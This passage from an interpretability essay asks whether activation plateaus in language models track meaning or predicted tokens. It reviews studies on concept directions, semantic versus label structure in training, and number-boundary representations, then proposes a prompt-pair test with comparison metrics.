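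The strongest reply comes from the experiments on mixtures of directions, in which concept directions broke plateaus sooner than their mixtures did. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built each concept direction from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts. In their example for gender, "He ran home" and "She ran home", both prompts end in the same token, so the difference at the last position comes from the context rather than the identity of that token. Random pairings of real activations had almost no such advantage over their mixtures, so something about the consistent contrast in the matched pairs matters.

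This rules out the last input token as the explanation for pairs built like the gender example. It may not rule it out for directions that contrast natural languages or programming languages, because text in two languages shares few tokens. The reported exponent is a mean over all of these directions.

Differences in the predicted token could explain the result even for gender. After "She ran home", the model should give more probability to "her" and less to "his", and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe no control for such differences. One control would be to group prompts by their top token, regardless of topic, and take the directions between groups, for instance by subtracting the average activation of prompts that predict "a" from that of prompts that predict "the". If these directions had exponents as high as the concept directions do, a consistent difference in prediction would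 be enough to explain the result.

In the steering examples, the topic changed but the first word didn't, which is some evidence that plateaus follow meaning rather than token identity. But neither these examples nor the exponents show whether two prompts with the same meaning share a plateau.

### Meaning first and labels later

Evidence on how training arranges a model's representations suggests that both readings could be right at different times. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from a puzzle about neural collapse, the tendency of classifiers trained to near-zero error to give all inputs with the same label the same representation, with the representations of different labels equally far apart. A long context rarely repeats in training data, so a language model is usually trained on only one next token for it. If that token works like a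 label, training should erase any similarity between contexts with different next tokens, yet language models clearly represent such similarities.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial languages in which they knew the true similarities. In the simplest language, each input consists of an identification number, a shade such as dark red, and a variant of a shape such as small circle. The correct output is a single label, here "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight labels. Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue square.

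Zhao and colleagues compared the similarities between last-layer representations during training with two patterns: a semantic pattern, which counts the attributes two inputs share, and a label pattern, which records only whether they have the same label. The representations matched the semantic pattern closely at around epoch 30 of 10,000 and later moved towards the label pattern. The same order appeared in two languages that were more complex, although traces of the semantic pattern remained in the most complex one.

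Inputs with the same label share every attribute in these languages, so grouping by label alone could produce some agreement with the semantic pattern. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of inputs with different labels, and the early rise and later decline remained.

If language models develop in the same way, plateaus might follow meaning more closely early in training than late in training. The larger artificial-language models generally moved further towards the label pattern, which fits the smaller contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts in the larger Qwen2 models. The match is only suggestive, because Zhao and colleagues didn't interpolate between activations or measure plateaus.

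The choice of metric would affect whether a plateau experiment could detect the change. In the semantic pattern, the similarity between two inputs is the number of attributes they share (2, 1 or 0). If these numbers were dot products between representations, a red circle would be 1.41 from a red square and 2 from a blue square. In the label pattern, the two distances would be equal. Relative distance would hide this difference between the patterns.

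The result also depends on the layer at which the experimenter records the output. The label pattern was generally strongest in the layers nearest the output. In the language of colours and shapes, the semantic pattern could persist in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last layer. In the other two languages, the upper layers often showed both patterns. Measuring distance between final states could therefore make plateaus look more closely tied to predicted tokens than measuring it at a middle layer would.

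Zhao and colleagues caution that their models saw the same examples thousands of times, while a language model mostly sees new text. In real text, the same short context also appears before several different next tokens. A large language model may therefore never reach the late stage, or reach it only for some kinds of text.

### A boundary between 9 and 10

Numbers are another way to separate an input's form from its meaning. Going from 9 to 10 and going from 10 to 11 both add one, but only the first step adds a digit. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters represent the first step as larger.

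Cacioli placed the numbers from 4 to 20 in ordinary sentences and measured the distances between their internal representations. One formula predicted these distances from the difference between the numbers' logarithms. A second formula added a fixed amount whenever one number was below 10 and the other was not. The table shows how much better the second formula matched the measured distances, as a difference between rank correlations. Each row gives the range across the six models.

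| Boundary tested | Advantage of the formula with a boundary |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 15, where the number of digits stays the same | Negative in all six models |
| 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| 150, where the number of digits stays the same | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| Between cold and hot, at about 22°C | −0.069 to −0.009 |
| Made-up words in a stated order | +0.004 to +0.017 |
| Made-up words without an order | −0.023 to +0.004 |

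Made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket" stood in for the numbers. When a preamble stated their order, the models represented that order, but with only a weak boundary. When asked about the number of digits, only Gemma and Qwen gave answers that switched at or near 10. Cacioli concludes that a change in the written form of the input is enough to produce a category boundary, even when a model can't report the category.

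The boundary appears even in Llama-3, which encodes both "9" and "10" as single tokens, so it doesn't require a change in token count. A change in written form describes the cause better.

This is evidence that the form of the input can shape a model's geometry largely independently of its meaning. However, the controls don't separate length from roundness, because 10 and 100 are both round and one digit longer than the number before them, while 15 is neither. A test at 20 or 50 would show whether roundness matters.

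The temperature result is also less clear than it looks. Cacioli ran a control with a boundary at 43°C, which has no linguistic significance. In four of the six models, the boundary between cold and hot fitted less badly than this control. In Qwen, for example, the advantage was −0.009 for the cold-hot boundary and −0.063 for the control. The two tests used different temperature ranges, so this doesn't prove that the models separate hot from cold, but it weakens the claim that meaning had no effect. Cacioli also notes that the line between hot and cold is vague and depends on context.

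These distances are between real activations, not along a path from one to another, so none of this measures a plateau. A large distance between two groups doesn't guarantee that the output responds strongly to a push between them. Cacioli pushed activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest, and measured how much the model's confidence changed when it judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, the change was 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where the boundary was more visible in the distances, the change was 0.018.

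### A test that separates meaning from prediction

An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying meaning and the top token independently while keeping the last input token fixed. This requires four kinds of prompt pair. Each example pair below differs by one word in the middle, and the expected top tokens are in brackets. The experimenter would have to check these expectations in the model being tested.

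| | Same top token | Different top token |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "I love this film because it" and "I love this movie because it" (is / is) | "He lives with his mother and" and "He lives with his mom and" (father / dad) |
| Different meaning | "I love this film because it" and "I hate this film because it" (is / is) | "He lives with his mother and" and "He lives with his wife and" (father / children) |

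Interpolating only the activation at the last position wouldn't be enough, because later attention layers would still attend to the original word in the middle of the prompt. The experimenter should interpolate at the changed word and every later position together, so that the end of the path reproduces the second prompt's output exactly. Both versions of the changed word must be single tokens so that the positions line up.

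If only the last input token matters, none of the four pairs should have a boundary. If any change of input word produces a boundary, all four should. Meaning and prediction lead to different expectations.

They agree about two of the pairs. For "film" and "movie", both predict no boundary under any metric. For "mother" and "wife", both predict a boundary under every metric. The other two pairs decide between them:

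| Metric | "mother" / "mom", if plateaus follow meaning | "mother" / "mom", if they follow the top token | "love" / "hate", if plateaus follow meaning | "love" / "hate", if they follow the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before the softmax | Steady change | Jump | Jump | Steady change |
| Logit difference between the two top tokens | Steady change | Jump | Undefined | Undefined |
| KL divergence | Flat start, then a gradual rise | Jump | Small jump | Small, gradual rise |
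| Top token | Changes once | Changes once | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |
| Meaning of the continuations | Doesn't change | Doesn't change | Jump | Gradual change |

The top-token score can't show whether plateaus follow meaning or token identity, because the experimenter fixes its values at both ends by choosing the prompts. KL could be misleading for "mother" and "mom", since it starts flat even if the final state moves at constant speed. The most useful metric is a distance measured before the softmax, preferably at a middle layer as well as at the end. For "love" and "hate", the experimenter could also sample continuations along the path and record what share of them criticise the film. If that share changed suddenly at the same place as the distance jumped, it would be good evidence that plateaus follow meaning.

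The experimenter would need many pairs of each kind, with paths of similar length. Otherwise the curve for "mother" and "mom" might be straight only because their activations are close together.

Plateaus could follow both meaning and token identity. Suppose the median steepest slope were 2 for pairs like "film" and "movie", which share a meaning and a top predicted token; 6 for pairs like "mother" and "mom", which share only a meaning; 3 for pairs like "love" and "hate", which share only a top token; and 7 for pairs like "mother" and "wife", which share neither. Changing the top token would then add 4 to the slope, whether or not the meaning changed, and changing the meaning would add 1. Plateaus would depend mostly on the top token and less on meaning.

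None of the four main plateau studies ran this test. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues are close in design, but in their languages two inputs with the same label always share the same attributes, so no pair corresponds to "love" and "hate". *Lost in Reordering* (2026) examines a case closer to "mother" and "mom", using mathematics problems that a model answers correctly in their original form but incorrectly after a reordering that preserves the meaning. Activations from the original run are patched into the reordered one to test whether the correct answer returns. That could show where in the model the two versions diverge, but it can't show whether a plateau boundary lies between the two activations, because it doesn't test any intermediate steps between them.
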